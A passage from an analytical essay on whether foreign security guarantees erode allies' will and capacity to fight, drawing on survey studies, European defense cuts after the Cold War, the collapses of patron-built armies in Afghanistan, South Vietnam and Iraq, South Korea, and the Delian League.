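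In their most detailed model, Jakobsen and Jakobsen analyzed more than 200,000 answers and controlled for age, sex, income, national pride, confidence in the armed forces, conscription, recent wars and several other factors. People in countries with at least 1,000 American troops had about 41 percent lower odds of answering "yes" than people in countries with fewer. If 72 percent would otherwise say yes, roughly the sample average, that lowers the figure to about 60 percent. The effect was slightly smaller with a cutoff of 500 troops and not statistically significant with a cutoff of 100. Jakobsen and Jakobsen therefore place the threshold between 100 and 500 troops. This is approximate, because the "more than 100" group also includes countries with tens of thousands of troops. In a simpler model that treated Germany and Japan separately, the effect held for cutoffs of 500 and 1,000 troops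 but not for alliance membership alone.

Four countries in the survey went from more than 500 American troops to fewer, and willingness to fight rose in only one of them. It rose from 80 to 85 percent in Croatia, but it fell in Australia and Canada, and in the Netherlands it dropped from 69 percent in 1990 to 49 percent in 2012. The lack of a consistent rise may mean that the differences between countries have causes other than American troops, or that attitudes formed under protection persist after the troops leave. Four countries are too few to distinguish between these explanations, and three of them remained under an American guarantee throughout.

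Telling an interviewer that one would fight is also very different from fighting. The question doesn't specify the war, so one person may imagine an invasion and another an expedition abroad. Jakobsen and Jakobsen calculated the percentages only from people who answered yes or no. The surveys end in 2014, the year Russia seized Crimea, when most Europeans had not had to consider the question seriously for a long time.

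### Is free riding overstated?

Lanoszka argues that free riding is much rarer than American politicians suppose. A weak state has the most to lose if its guarantor abandons it, so trusting another country with its survival would be reckless. European defense budgets fell after the Cold War because no urgent threat remained. During the Cold War, several allies doubted the American guarantee enough to consider acquiring nuclear weapons, and the United States pressed them not to. On this view, their dependence was part of a bargain that the United States wanted. Lanoszka also doubts that more spending by small allies would achieve much. Russia had almost 900,000 active troops in 2015, while Poland had 100,000 and the Baltic states had between 5,000 and 12,000 each.

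Robert Gates, the US defense secretary until 2011, worried that years of low spending would leave allies unable to rebuild their defenses if American protection ended. Lanoszka answers that allies near Russia began to arm once they felt threatened. Lithuania, for example, reintroduced conscription in 2015.

Supporters of the free-riding view can cite the Cato Institute's figures, which show the imbalance persisting for decades, including when the Soviet threat was greatest. The identification problem weakens that reply, but they have two better ones. First, much of Lanoszka's case concerns who is to blame, but giving up the nuclear option left West Germany dependent regardless of who proposed the deal. Second, the argument about distrust also fits the statistical evidence, because spending seems to fall mainly where allies have good reasons for trust.

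Low threat is a stronger objection to the claim that the guarantee caused disarmament. If Europe would have disarmed after 1991 with or without NATO, the guarantee didn't cause it. The Baltic states make this hard to judge. Latvia and Lithuania let their defense spending fall toward 1 percent of GDP after the 2008 financial crisis, although Latvia borders Russia and Lithuania borders Russia's Kaliningrad exclave. They might not have risked this without NATO membership, or they might have run out of money. Estonia, under the same guarantee, had been spending around 2 percent or more.

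Lanoszka's answer to Gates is weaker because it shows only that governments react. A conscription law or a larger budget marks the start of rebuilding but gives little indication of how long it will take.

### The version of the premise that survives

The evidence supports a narrower premise than the original argument's, namely that a guarantee tends to lower a state's defense effort if the state has good reason to trust it and feels no pressing threat. Small states are not especially prone to this, and a guarantor that demands forces in return may prevent it, as the results for NATO suggest. The evidence that guarantees also reduce willingness to fight is weaker, because it rests mostly on comparisons between countries that differ in many other ways.

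The reduction is also moderate. States without a defense pact in DiGiuseppe and Poast's data spent an average of 3.5 percent of GDP on their militaries. By the two long-run estimates, a state that spent this much and then gained a democratic ally would be spending between 2.1 and 2.9 percent 20 years later. That is still enough to maintain an army, but we can't tell from spending alone whether the army could fight without the ally's help.

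## What European armed forces lost after the Cold War

During the Cold War, European states routinely spent an average of more than 3 percent of GDP on defense, according to *Defending Europe Without the United States* (2025), a study by the International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), a London think tank. *Europe can defend itself* (Posen, 2020) put the more recent average at 1.5 percent. A country whose economy has grown can halve that share and still keep a capable army, so judging whether Europe lost the capacity to fight requires looking at what its armies still had in 2022.

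### Germany from 1990 to 2022

*Zeitenwende* (Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné, 2023) describes how reunification left Germany with two armies, a lot of incompatible equipment and no obvious enemy. A treaty signed in September 1990 limited its forces to 370,000 people, so part of the reduction that followed was a condition of reunification. But German governments soon went well below the limit. By 2007 the country had 250,000 troops, even though it still had conscription, which it suspended in 2011. Defense spending fell from roughly 2.5 percent of GDP in 1990 to a low of 1.1 percent in 2005, and then stayed between 1.2 and 1.4 percent.

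Heavy weapons declined much more sharply, as these figures from Bruegel's *Fit for war in decades* (2024) show. (Bruegel is a think tank in Brussels.)

| | 1992 | 2004 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | over 4,000 | 2,400 | about 340 |
| Howitzers | over 3,000 | almost 1,000 | 120 |

The number of fighter jets fell by more than half. Germany saved somewhere between €400 billion and €600 billion over the three decades.

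Some of this was deliberate, because German missions in Afghanistan after 2001 and later in Africa called for lighter equipment. The poor condition of the forces that Germany kept is harder to justify. In *How Would Europe Defend Itself?*, Sweeney (2023) recalls that some German soldiers used broomsticks in place of missing weapons at an exercise in Norway in 2014, and that 18 of the army's new Puma fighting vehicles broke down during an exercise for rapid-response forces. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the head of the German army, General Alfons Mais, wrote that his force was "more or less empty-handed".

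France's forces also shrank, and their readiness was poor, even though France had its own nuclear weapons and decades of experience fighting in Africa. Tenenbaum and Péria-Peigné give it 290,000 troops in 1991 and 260,000 in 2007, but the first figure looks too low to include all of France's conscripts, so the real fall was probably larger. A 2018 study found that only one in three French military helicopters worked. By Sweeney's count, France had 13 multiple rocket launchers in 2023, seven fewer than the United States had already given Ukraine.

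These losses were mostly of troops and equipment. The ability to develop and produce weapons declined less. German companies could still design and build modern tanks, howitzers and air-defense systems, but production was slow. Germany ordered 105 Leopard 2 tanks in July 2024 and expected to receive the last of them by 2030.

### The shell shortage after 2022

Artillery ammunition is a good test of how much that slowness matters, because shells are simple and European factories had never stopped making them. But the factories were producing at peacetime rates, and the war in Ukraine used up ammunition far faster than planners had assumed. In March 2023 EU governments promised Ukraine a million rounds within 12 months, and by the deadline they had delivered about half.

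In 2024, Ukrainian soldiers in the most important sectors of the Donbas front consistently reported that the Russians fired five or even ten shells for each of theirs, according to Bruegel. European factories were only partly responsible, since North Korea was supplying Russia and the US Congress had held up a large aid package for months. Europe's fragmented arms industry made the shortage worse, because 155mm shells that supposedly met a common NATO standard were not fully interchangeable.

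European output has grown since then, but Stewart's *A European Way of War Without the United States* (IISS, 2026) reports that stocks remain uneven and that replacing what an army fires still takes months. Europe had kept the know-how but lost production capacity, which it had time to rebuild because the Ukrainians were doing the fighting.

### The functions the United States supplied

Enabling functions are harder to count than tanks. Europe already relied on the United States for several of them before 1990, so it is more accurate to say that Europe never built those than that it lost them.

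**Intelligence and satellites.** European states have 49 military satellites for intelligence and communications (Posen, *European Military Autonomy*, 2025). They are much weaker at combining intelligence from satellites, aircraft, intercepted signals and spies, and getting it to commanders in time to use. Posen found little evidence that the EU could do this at close to wartime speed. The United States did it for Ukraine through an army center in Wiesbaden, Germany, but briefly stopped in March 2025. Narrowing the gap may be fairly cheap. An IISS report on space, covered by the news site Defence24, estimated that closing Europe's most critical gaps in space would cost about $10 billion over ten years. Persuading national intelligence agencies to share what they know could be harder.

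NATO's top military commander in Europe is always an American. Stewart notes that Americans are a minority of the staff in NATO's operational headquarters but hold many of the senior posts and do much of the work of coordinating intelligence, targeting, cyber and space operations. Without them, Britain, France, Germany and Poland would probably compete for the top jobs. Even now, national governments and officers can override a NATO commander. At the end of the Kosovo campaign in 1999, the NATO commander, General Wesley Clark, ordered British troops to block Russian forces moving into Pristina airport, and the British commander on the ground, General Mike Jackson, refused.

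**Airlift and refuelling.** Europeans provide up to 60 percent of NATO's capabilities in some areas, but the United States typically provides an outsized share of heavy airlift, former NATO spokesperson Oana Lungescu told Politico (*Trump's attacks force Europe to speed up post-America defense plans*, 2025). She thought some of the gaps would be very hard to fill within a year or two. The clearest evidence on aerial refuelling comes from Libya.

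Europe has lost air defenses it once had. The IISS's *European Integrated Air and Missile Defence* (2025) describes how NATO protected European airspace during the Cold War with large numbers of fighters and several belts of surface-to-air missiles. For defense against ballistic missiles at high altitude, however, Europe relies on the United States, through interceptor sites in Romania and Poland and American warships. European armies' own systems, such as Patriot and SAMP/T, engage missiles near the end of their flight and protect a much smaller area.

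**Long-range strike.** European forces have good cruise missiles but, according to Stewart, only hundreds of long-range precision weapons rather than thousands. They could hit air bases and other fixed sites, but without American surveillance they would find fewer moving targets, such as supply columns and reserves heading to the front.

Europeans depend on the United States even for weapons they own outright. The F-35 fighter needs American spare parts and regular updates to its mission data. If these stopped, Stewart expects the aircraft would keep flying at first, then gradually become less available and less effective. A count of aircraft would not show the early stages of this decline.

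The 2011 Libya campaign required several of these functions against a weak opponent. American and British cruise missiles quickly damaged Libya's air defenses, and mostly American forces suppressed what remained afterwards. European air forces flew most of the strike missions, but they depended on the United States for surveillance, refuelling, help with targeting and supplies of precision weapons. Several countries ran short of guided bombs during the campaign. Surprise doesn't explain the shortages, because the Europeans had chosen to fight and had described the operation as European-led.

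### The price of replacing the Americans

The IISS study of May 2025 estimated the cost to European NATO members of filling such gaps. It assumed that there would be a ceasefire in Ukraine by mid-2025, and that the United States would then announce that it would begin leaving NATO and move its troops, equipment and stocks out of Europe to concentrate on the Indo-Pacific.

The IISS researchers estimated that by 2027 Russia's ground forces could have as much active equipment as before the invasion of Ukraine, enough to pose a serious threat to the Baltic states in particular. They then estimated which American conventional forces Europe was counting on, including 128,000 troops, and the cost of replacing them. Buying the equipment and maintaining it over a 25-year service life would cost about $1 trillion, on top of the increases European governments had already planned.

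The procurement list reported in Euromaidan Press' *600 tanks, 400 fighter jets, two aircraft carriers* (2025) also includes 800 tracked infantry fighting vehicles, 20 destroyers and ten nuclear submarines. Espreso, a Ukrainian news outlet, lists 24 Patriot or SAMP/T batteries and six airborne early-warning aircraft as well. The 400 combat aircraft alone could cost up to $64 billion, according to The National (2025).

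The IISS assumed in its study that the equipment would last 25 years. News reports can mistake this for the time Europe would need to acquire it. Coi (2025), in *Replacing US military support in Europe would cost $1T*, wrote that it would take Europe a quarter of a century to replace the Americans. Coi puts the initial purchases at $226 billion to $344 billion, so most of the $1 trillion is for later costs.

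Spread evenly, the total is $40 billion a year, which Europe could afford. Bruegel's *Defending Europe without the US* (2025), written with the Kiel Institute for the World Economy, gives a much higher estimate, suggesting that Europe could need 300,000 more troops and at least €250 billion more a year in the short term. The two estimates measure slightly different things, since the IISS priced a replacement for American forces while Bruegel estimated what it would take to deter Russia.

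Production is the tighter limit. The IISS found little new investment in factories for ships and aircraft, which Europe would need in large numbers. In its scenario, the warning time, W, is about two years, from mid-2025 to 2027. The IISS gives no single figure for the rebuild time, R, but it describes short-term replacement as "very challenging" and says that with a few more years it "would not be an impossible task". This suggests that R is longer than W but far shorter than 25 years.

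### Large inventories and weak integration

Stewart, the IISS's senior fellow for land warfare, considered a harsher case in June 2026, in which Europe has to fight immediately with its existing forces and without American help. European NATO members matched or exceeded Russia in several categories of equipment. The Heinrich Böll Foundation counts 1.86 million active military personnel in these countries' forces, compared with fewer than 100,000 American troops in Europe. "In aggregate terms, Europe is not hollow," Stewart writes. The problem is getting these forces to fight together.

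Stewart describes how one weakness would lead to others. With less surveillance, commanders would be less sure where an attack would come, so they would spread their units along a wider front and have fewer at the point of attack. With fewer weapons for destroying air defenses, their air forces would control the sky only in some places and for short periods. Ground troops would then rely more on artillery, which uses up the ammunition Europe is short of. Commanders planning a counterattack would know less about minefields and enemy reserves, so they would advance slowly.

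Europe wouldn't necessarily lose such a war. Its best strategy, in Stewart's view, would be to deny Russia a quick victory and hold on until Europe's larger population and economy began to count. It would depend on European governments staying united, and EUISS's *Rebuilding deterrence* (2026) shows how far they are from acting as one. Europe spends about half as much on defense as the United States, but its divided forces and procurement keep it from getting comparable fighting power for the money. (The EUISS is the EU's own security think tank.)

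Stewart expects the main equipment gaps to begin closing within two or three years if European governments keep to their current plans. Command experience and the habit of working together without American direction would take longer to develop. Europe could reorganize if American help ended well before a Russian attack, but if the two happened together, it would be fighting while its command arrangements were at their weakest.

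### Posen's case that Europe can defend itself

Posen, a political scientist at MIT, thinks the pessimists have underestimated Europe. He first criticized an earlier IISS study, from 2019, in which Russia occupies Lithuania and part of Poland after the United States has left NATO. The Europeans can't drive the Russians out, and the IISS estimated that closing the gaps in their forces would cost $288 billion to $357 billion, according to the World Economic Forum's *How much would it cost to defend Europe without U.S. help?* (2019). Posen objected that the choice of scenario largely decided the result, because retaking territory requires much stronger forces than holding it. He applied the same method to a different scenario and concluded that Europe probably already had enough brigades and squadrons. They were short of spare parts, ammunition and training, but governments could fix those shortages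 faster than they could create new units.

In a 2025 paper, Posen counts 72 brigades in NATO's northern and central countries, excluding the United States. Russia has 70 to 80 regiments and about 40 independent brigades, or 110 to 120 units in all. Posen treats a Western brigade as at least 50 percent more capable than a Russian unit, so the 72 brigades are worth about 108 Russian units. Russia would also have to keep some forces facing Ukraine, Finland, the Caucasus and China. Posen argues that Europe should first prepare ten brigades that could quickly reinforce Poland, which has 14 of its own.

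Giltner (2025) also argues in *Their Own Two Feet* that Europe could deter Russia without American troops. Giltner proposes that European forces defend in depth and avoid deep strikes into Russia, which would reduce their need for one of the capabilities they lack.

The case has weak points. Posen assumes that between a third and a half of the 21 British, French and German brigades could deploy at the start of a crisis. That gives seven to ten, so the three countries could supply the ten-brigade force only at the top of that range. The Baltic states are a bigger problem. Defending their 750-kilometer border as densely as the Ukrainians defend theirs would take about 30 brigades, and the Baltic states have nine. Posen would instead use the force in Poland to threaten Kaliningrad and Belarus. This may be sensible, but it brings back some of the offensive operations that he criticized the IISS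 for assuming.

In *Illusions of Autonomy*, Meijer and Brooks (2021) object that European governments disagree too deeply about what threatens them to build a common defense, and that closing their military shortfalls would take a long time and a lot of money. Sweeney partly agrees with each side, arguing that Europe could probably handle a defensive war but that an abrupt American withdrawal would catch it unprepared.

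Posen and Stewart agree more than the titles of their papers suggest. Both think Europe has enough units for a defensive war but is weak at combining intelligence and short of munitions. They differ mainly over the 50 percent advantage that Posen gives Western brigades for their better equipment, better training and larger supporting units. Stewart's argument implies that some of this advantage would disappear with the Americans, because the same tanks and aircraft would achieve less without the system that coordinates them. If all of it disappeared, 72 brigades would face 110 to 120 Russian units of equal quality. Without the Americans, the advantage would probably be somewhere between zero and 50 percent, but there has been no European war without American help from which to estimate it.

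### The guarantee or the missing threat?

These losses happened under an American guarantee, but the guarantee may not have caused them. The Warsaw Pact and the Soviet Union dissolved in 1991, and Russia's economy shrank by roughly 40 percent during the 1990s, according to IAI's *NATO doesn't need the US to defend Europe*. The IISS writes that between 1991 and February 2022, no equal power threatened Europe in a way that required comprehensive air and missile defense. The United States, which had no guarantor, also cut its defense spending from more than 5 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 3 percent in 2000.

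Some European states outside NATO also spent little on defense after the Cold War. Sweden, which didn't join until 2024, cut its defense spending from roughly 2.5 percent of GDP in 1990 to about 1 percent in the mid-2010s, a decline similar to Germany's. It suspended conscription in 2010, a year before Germany did. Austria, which is still neutral, was spending well under 1 percent by the 2010s. Finland, which has a long border with Russia and joined NATO only in 2023, kept conscription throughout and has 12 brigades by Posen's count, compared with Germany's eight and a half. Judging by these few countries, distance from Russia mattered more than NATO membership.

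The comparison is imperfect because Sweden had secretly prepared during the Cold War to receive Western military help, so it was partly a protected state too. A fully unprotected European country would be a better test, but it is hard to name one.

The timing of Germany's cuts fits the low-threat explanation less well. Between 2004 and 2021 Germany got rid of about 86 percent of its remaining tanks, even though Russia invaded Georgia in 2008 and seized Crimea in 2014. Several countries in Central and Eastern Europe had begun to rebuild by then. Germany raised its defense budget after Crimea, but too little to reverse the decline. Trust in the United States could explain this, but so could Germany's trade with Russia, its need for Russian gas, and many German politicians' belief that trade would keep the peace.

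The best evidence that the guarantee influenced European forces is the kind of capabilities they lacked. A low threat explains why most European governments, in NATO or not, kept fewer tanks. It explains less well why European air forces bombing Libya in 2011 had to rely on American refuelling aircraft and targeting staff, since European governments had been sending forces abroad for years and had a use for both. They did without their own because the Americans supplied them, and sometimes because Washington discouraged them from duplicating what NATO already had.

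## Armies built by a foreign patron that collapsed when support ended

Without American help, European armies would fight less well, but they would still have working defense ministries, arms factories and soldiers who trusted that they would be paid. The Afghan army that collapsed in August 2021 and the South Vietnamese army that collapsed in April 1975 had little of this. Both were large and well armed, with years of combat experience.

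An army built by a foreign patron depends on it for more than weapons. The patron's aircraft find the enemy, bring ammunition to remote outposts and carry out the wounded. Its money pays the soldiers, and its officials press the local government to pass that money on. Its support also gives soldiers in isolated posts a reason to fight, because they expect relief to come and neighboring posts to hold. Once they stop expecting this, an early surrender may be their best chance of survival. Each surrender gives the next post more reason to give up, so an army that has fought for years can collapse in days.

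### The army the United States built in Afghanistan

The fullest account of the Afghan collapse is *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), by the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), a watchdog Congress created to audit American spending there. According to the report, the United States allocated nearly $90 billion to the Afghan army, air force and police from 2002 onwards. It modeled them on its own military, with commandos, advanced aircraft, a corps of sergeants that had no precedent in Afghan military history, and a computerized supply system.

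Contractors ran that supply system and gave Afghans little access to it, because American officials worried about theft. Afghan units in the field kept paper records that had no link to the computers. Several former ministers and generals told SIGAR that they didn't know what was in their own depots.

American decisions also made the Afghan air force more dependent. Afghans already did most of the maintenance on their Soviet-designed Mi-17 helicopters, and in 2017 American advisers expected them to do all of it by 2019. But the Pentagon was replacing the Mi-17 with the more complex American Black Hawk, partly because of Russia's annexation of Crimea and a lack of Russian spare parts. With that change, the advisers no longer expected the air force to be self-sufficient before 2030. In 2020, foreign contractors still did all the maintenance on the Black Hawks.

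American commanders were supposed to train Afghan forces and win battles at the same time. Because American troops fought better, the commanders often had them lead missions or supply the air support, evacuation, logistics and intelligence that the Afghans lacked. The official ratings obscured this dependence. In 2010 the lowest grade for a unit changed from "ineffective" to "established". From August 2011 the highest grade was "independent with advisors", although the goal was a force that needed no advisors.

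Even President Ashraf Ghani overestimated how much Afghan forces could do alone, according to an official close to him. When commanders reported that they carried out 95 percent of their operations independently, Ghani assumed this included supply and reconnaissance. He learned that it did not only a few months before the collapse.

### From the Doha agreement to the fall of Kabul

American aircraft carried out 7,423 strikes in Afghanistan in 2019, the most since at least 2009, and senior Afghan officials told SIGAR that their forces were regaining territory. On February 29, 2020, the United States signed an agreement with the Taliban in Doha, promising to withdraw all its troops and contractors within 14 months. The number of strikes fell to 1,631 that year, almost half of them before the agreement. Strikes averaged roughly 85 a month after it, compared with more than 600 a month in 2019.

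With fewer aircraft overhead, Taliban fighters could gather in large groups and cut the roads. The Afghan government had scattered its troops across hundreds or even thousands of checkpoints, many of which now relied on helicopters for supplies. It sent commandos to rescue checkpoints under attack and often left the commandos there, though they carried only 72 hours of supplies.

The maintenance contractors began leaving in May 2021. They had been able to repair a damaged Black Hawk within 24 hours, but from June it had to go to Dubai for weeks or months, and a single bullet could ground one. General Sami Sadat, who commanded an army corps in the south, said that 60 percent of the Black Hawks were out of service within months. The army still had plenty of ammunition in its depots, but a resident of the western province of Badghis described soldiers surrendering because they had no water or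 bullets.

From 2019 the United States provided $750 million a year for salaries, yet many soldiers and police went unpaid for months. Taliban commanders and village elders called outposts to offer safe passage, and sometimes cash, in return for surrender. The Taliban took most districts through such deals. Beginning on August 6, they captured 33 of the country's 34 provinces in ten days. By the time Ghani fled on August 15, six of the army's seven corps had surrendered or dissolved. The seventh fought for two more days, until it received an order to stop.

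Hekmat Karzai, a former Afghan deputy foreign minister, said that 45,000 members of the country's security forces had died in four years, so unwillingness to fight can't fully explain their collapse.

### Months of warning and years of rebuilding

The Afghan government had about 17 months of warning counting from the Doha agreement, but only four from April 14, 2021, when President Biden confirmed that U.S. troops would leave. Rebuilding the army would have taken much longer. The day before Kabul fell, the army chief, General Hibatullah Alizai, proposed holding the capital and creating a new force there, which he thought would take five to ten years.

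The government also lost most of that warning time because Ghani's officials thought the Americans would leave only after the Taliban had made peace with Kabul. They expected Biden to cancel the Doha agreement, and they remembered that American forces had come back to save the cities of Kunduz in 2015 and Ghazni in 2018. Their view had some basis, since senior American generals were recommending that a few thousand troops stay. Ghani didn't announce a national security strategy until July 26, 2021, nearly 17 months after the agreement and less than three weeks before he fled. The delay d was almost as long as the warning W, so the exposed period R + d − W was about as long as the rebuild time R.

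An earlier start might still have helped, because the government didn't need a complete modern army to survive a little longer. American officers had urged the government for years to abandon remote checkpoints and concentrate on the cities. In August 2019, a conference of Afghan and foreign specialists had recommended a force that could manage with less outside help. The government carried out none of the conference's recommendations.

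### Corruption, dismissals and the Pentagon's objections

Afghan officers stole fuel, sold ammunition (some of it to the Taliban) and collected the pay of "ghost soldiers" who had died, deserted or never existed, so nobody knows how large the force really was. Khalid Payenda, the last finance minister, claimed that at least 80 percent of the 300,000 troops on the books were ghosts. Sadat insisted that the army had largely solved the problem. SIGAR checked 175,195 personnel records and found duplicate or invalid identity numbers in 8,109, less than 5 percent, but such a check wouldn't detect a real soldier who had gone home. Shortly before the collapse, one official reportedly learned that Kandahar City was defended by 700 police officers, not the 14,000 he had believed.

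Ghani made matters worse because he kept replacing commanders, often with loyalists from his own ethnic group. By 2021 he had replaced more than half of the district police chiefs and almost all of the army corps commanders. Many of the new police chiefs didn't know their districts, so they had little chance of rallying local people when the Taliban came to bargain.

SIGAR has weighed these causes differently over time. Its interim report, *Collapse of the Afghan National Defense and Security Forces* (2022), called the American decision to withdraw the "single most important factor". The final summary omits that phrase and gives more space to Afghan politics, but still concludes that the commitment to a rapid withdrawal made the army's collapse inevitable.

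The Pentagon disputed two of the findings. It said that American officials had kept the Afghan government informed about the withdrawal, and that the Afghan force had ended up as light infantry with a capable air force, which suited a war against insurgents. SIGAR answered that Afghan leaders had heard the signals but refused to believe them. It also questioned whether the force was light, pointing out that the United States had supplied nearly 300 aircraft, hundreds of howitzers and 24,000 armored Humvees. The Pentagon's letter helps explain the Afghan leaders' disbelief, because it describes American officials reassuring them throughout 2020 and 2021 that their army was very capable and that aid would continue.

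Much of SIGAR's evidence comes from interviews with former Afghan and American officials, many of whom have reasons to blame Ghani or each other. SIGAR interviewed no Taliban officials, Ghani declined to answer its questions about the collapse, and the Pentagon and State Department gave it few documents.

### South Vietnam after the American withdrawal

The last American combat troops left South Vietnam in March 1973, but some support continued. Texas Tech University's *April 30, 1975* describes an office, set up by 50 American officers, that managed aid and helped the contractors who stayed behind. The South Vietnamese army lasted two more years.

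U.S. military aid to South Vietnam then shrank. The administration wanted $1.45 billion for the fiscal year that began in July 1974, according to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, but Congress appropriated $700 million, according to the historian Edwin Moïse. Military History Now's *The Fall of Saigon* (2025) reports that by late 1974, South Vietnamese aircraft could fly only a few hours a month and each soldier received 85 rounds of ammunition a month. The oil embargo of 1973–74 had also damaged the economy, and the government was struggling to pay its troops.

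In March 1975, North Vietnam attacked in the central highlands. President Nguyen Van Thieu ordered a retreat that turned into a rout, and Saigon fell on April 30. In Moïse's account, enough units broke to make an organized defense impossible, though not all did.

American officials disagreed about whether more aid would make a difference. HistoryNet recounts a visit to Saigon by General Frederick Weyand, the US Army's chief of staff, in the final weeks of the war. He and Ambassador Graham Martin mainly blamed the shortage of ammunition and fuel, and thought a quick delivery could help the country hold out until the rains came. Colonel William LeGro, the intelligence chief of the American office that managed the aid, told Weyand it was too late for aid and only massive bombing by B-52s could prevent defeat.

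Saigon had also wasted supplies. According to War on the Rocks (2017), its army launched large offensives for months after the ceasefire and spread itself across positions it couldn't hold, many of which it later lost along with their troops and ammunition. The cuts would have hurt a more careful government less. But Saigon also faced a much stronger enemy than the Taliban. In the two years before the final offensive, North Vietnam moved 100,000 fresh troops and large quantities of Soviet artillery and armor into the South, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of Saigon*, so even a fully supplied army might have lost.

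Like Ghani, Thieu expected to be rescued. The United States had promised to respond with force if North Vietnam broke the ceasefire, and almost to the end Thieu wondered aloud when the B-52s would return. Pentagon analysts were also too optimistic, having predicted that South Vietnam was in no danger of a decisive defeat in the 1975 dry season.

### The Soviet-backed Afghan government and the Iraqi army at Mosul

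Afghanistan's army held the main cities for three years after Soviet troops left in February 1989, though many foreign observers had expected President Mohammad Najibullah's government to fall within months. The army defeated a major rebel attack on the eastern city of Jalalabad that spring. The Soviet Union continued to send weapons, fuel, food and money, which Najibullah used partly to keep local militias on his side. Those deliveries stopped at the start of 1992. Within months his most important militia commander, Abdul Rashid Dostum, had changed sides, and the government fell in April.

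The end of Soviet aid explains the timing of the Afghan government's collapse in 1992 better than Najibullah's leadership does, since he was still the leader that year. His leadership may explain why he did better than Ghani. The anthropologist Thomas Barfield told SIGAR that it was largely why Najibullah's government lasted so long.

Iraq differs because it had oil money and could pay its own soldiers. American troops left in December 2011. In June 2014 the extremist group Islamic State attacked Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, with probably fewer than 2,000 fighters at first. The garrison had tens of thousands of soldiers and police on paper. Senior commanders fled, their units dissolved, and the city fell in less than a week. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki had appointed many officers for their loyalty, and his successor later said investigators had found 50,000 ghost soldiers on the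 army's payroll. The Iraqi state survived with help from Shia militias, Iran and renewed American airstrikes, but its forces didn't fully recapture Mosul until July 2017.

| Force | When support fell | Time to collapse | What failed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Vietnam | Troops left March 1973; smaller aid budget from July 1974 | 25 months after the troops left; 10 after the aid cut | Ammunition, fuel and flying hours |
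| Najibullah's Afghanistan | Troops left February 1989; aid ended January 1992 | 38 months after the troops left; under 4 after aid ended | Supplies and the loyalty of militias |
| Iraqi units at Mosul | Troops left December 2011 | 30 months | Command |
| Ghani's Afghanistan | Airstrikes cut from March 2020; contractors left from May 2021 | 17 months after the first cut; about 3 after contractors began leaving | Air support and resupply |

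The departure of a patron's troops doesn't reliably predict when the army it built will collapse. Najibullah's government survived for more than three years after Soviet soldiers left, then fell less than four months after Soviet supplies stopped. South Vietnam also held out after American troops left, until its supplies ran low. In less than 18 months, Ghani's army lost the American troops, the maintenance crews and most of the air support that the Americans had designed it to need.

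### Did dependence cause the collapses?

Perhaps these armies fell because their governments were weak, and dependence was only another symptom of that weakness. A corrupt and divided government is more likely to need a patron and more likely to lose a war. In that case, dependent armies would collapse more often than others even if dependence did no harm.

We can partly test whether losing a patron's support causes an army to collapse by comparing different periods of the war in Afghanistan. When the United States reduced air support and advising in 2015, the Taliban captured Kunduz and an Afghan army corps in the south collapsed. American special forces and aircraft returned, and the government recovered much of what it had lost. In 2019, with far more airstrikes, its forces were advancing. In 2021, without most of that help, they collapsed. Afghan corruption was severe throughout, so it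 can't explain these changes by itself. Commanders and Taliban tactics also changed, among other things, but the close match between American support and Afghan results suggests that losing the support helped cause the collapse.

Weak government better explains why the Afghans still needed that support after 20 years. SIGAR reported in 2017 that the Afghan army was losing about a third of its members every year. At that rate, fewer than a third of a unit's soldiers would remain after three years, too few to build up much experience. American help sometimes weakened the government further. When Afghan officials stole fuel, the Pentagon took over buying it, which limited the theft but gave the Afghans less practice in supplying themselves. In South Vietnam, SIGAR notes, army units didn't regularly patrol outside their bases until American forces began to leave. Without a patron, though, either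 government might have had a much smaller army or fallen sooner.

These collapses bear more directly on warning and rebuild time than on atrophy or free riding. Patrons left or cut their aid, local leaders misjudged how much help they would still get, and an army that had never learned to supply itself couldn't learn in the time available. The collapses are not evidence of atrophy, because none of these armies lost an ability to fight alone through years of neglect. Nor were the Afghans free riding in any ordinary sense, given how many of them died.

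### South Korea

South Korea is the main reason to doubt that a weak state with a powerful patron must end up this way. In the late 1940s many of its soldiers couldn't shoot properly, its army had few facilities and little equipment, and 40 years of Japanese rule had wrecked its civic institutions. American combat troops left in June 1949. North Korea invaded a year later and took Seoul in three days. South Korea would probably belong in the table above if the United States had not come back to fight.

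The Americans then took control of the South Korean army, including its budgets and promotions. SIGAR doubts that this would have been politically possible in Vietnam or Afghanistan. It cites the scholars Stephen Biddle, Julia Macdonald and Ryan Baker, who argue that American control worked in Korea because the invasion had given President Syngman Rhee and the United States the same immediate goal. The Americans and South Koreans also had decades to train literate recruits, overcome the language barrier and build a supply system.

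By SIGAR's figures, the effort has cost about $3 billion a year over seven decades, compared with about $4.5 billion a year over two decades for the Afghan effort. The amounts may not be strictly comparable, but they suggest that Afghanistan lacked time more than money. The repeated American deadlines also gave officers a reason to do a job themselves instead of teaching it.

But time alone doesn't explain the difference. South Korea developed a stable government and a rich economy, and SIGAR suggests that these help produce a strong army rather than the other way around. South Koreans also had a reason to build up their own forces, particularly when they began to doubt American protection in the 1970s. Their army is now highly capable, but American troops are still in the country, so nobody has seen how well it would fight without them.

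## Athens' allies and Roman Britain: the ancient evidence

Two ancient cases come closer than the collapses in Afghanistan and South Vietnam to showing that protected peoples forget how to fight. Many of Athens' allies had their own warships when they joined its alliance, and the British tribes had fought one another, and then Rome, before Rome conquered them.

### Money in place of ships

In 478 BC many Greek cities formed the alliance now called the Delian League, under Athens, to continue the war against Persia. Each member owed either money or ships with crews. In *The Athenian Navy and Allied Naval Contributions in the Pentecontaetia*, Blackman (1969) guesses that the allies together owed up to 200 ships at first, and Athens perhaps 150. After 450 BC only three allies, the islands of Lesbos, Chios and Samos, still sent ships regularly.

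Thucydides explains in his *History of the Peloponnesian War* why most of Athens' allies arranged to pay money instead of serving. Athens was strict about service, and the allies disliked long campaigns away from home. Athens spent the money on its own navy, and an ally that rebelled found itself "without resources or experience for war". This is probably the earliest clear statement of the argument that protected peoples lose the ability to fight.

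Blackman accepts an estimate that the League counted one talent of silver, roughly the cost of building a warship, as equal to one warship. Suppose an ally that owes ten ships starts paying ten talents a year instead and lets its ships rot, and Athens uses the first payment to build ten ships. The ally now has ten fewer ships and Athens has ten more, so the gap between them has widened by twenty. Unlike the free riders in Olson and Zeckhauser's model, Athens' allies kept paying, and their payments funded the fleet they would face if they tried to leave.

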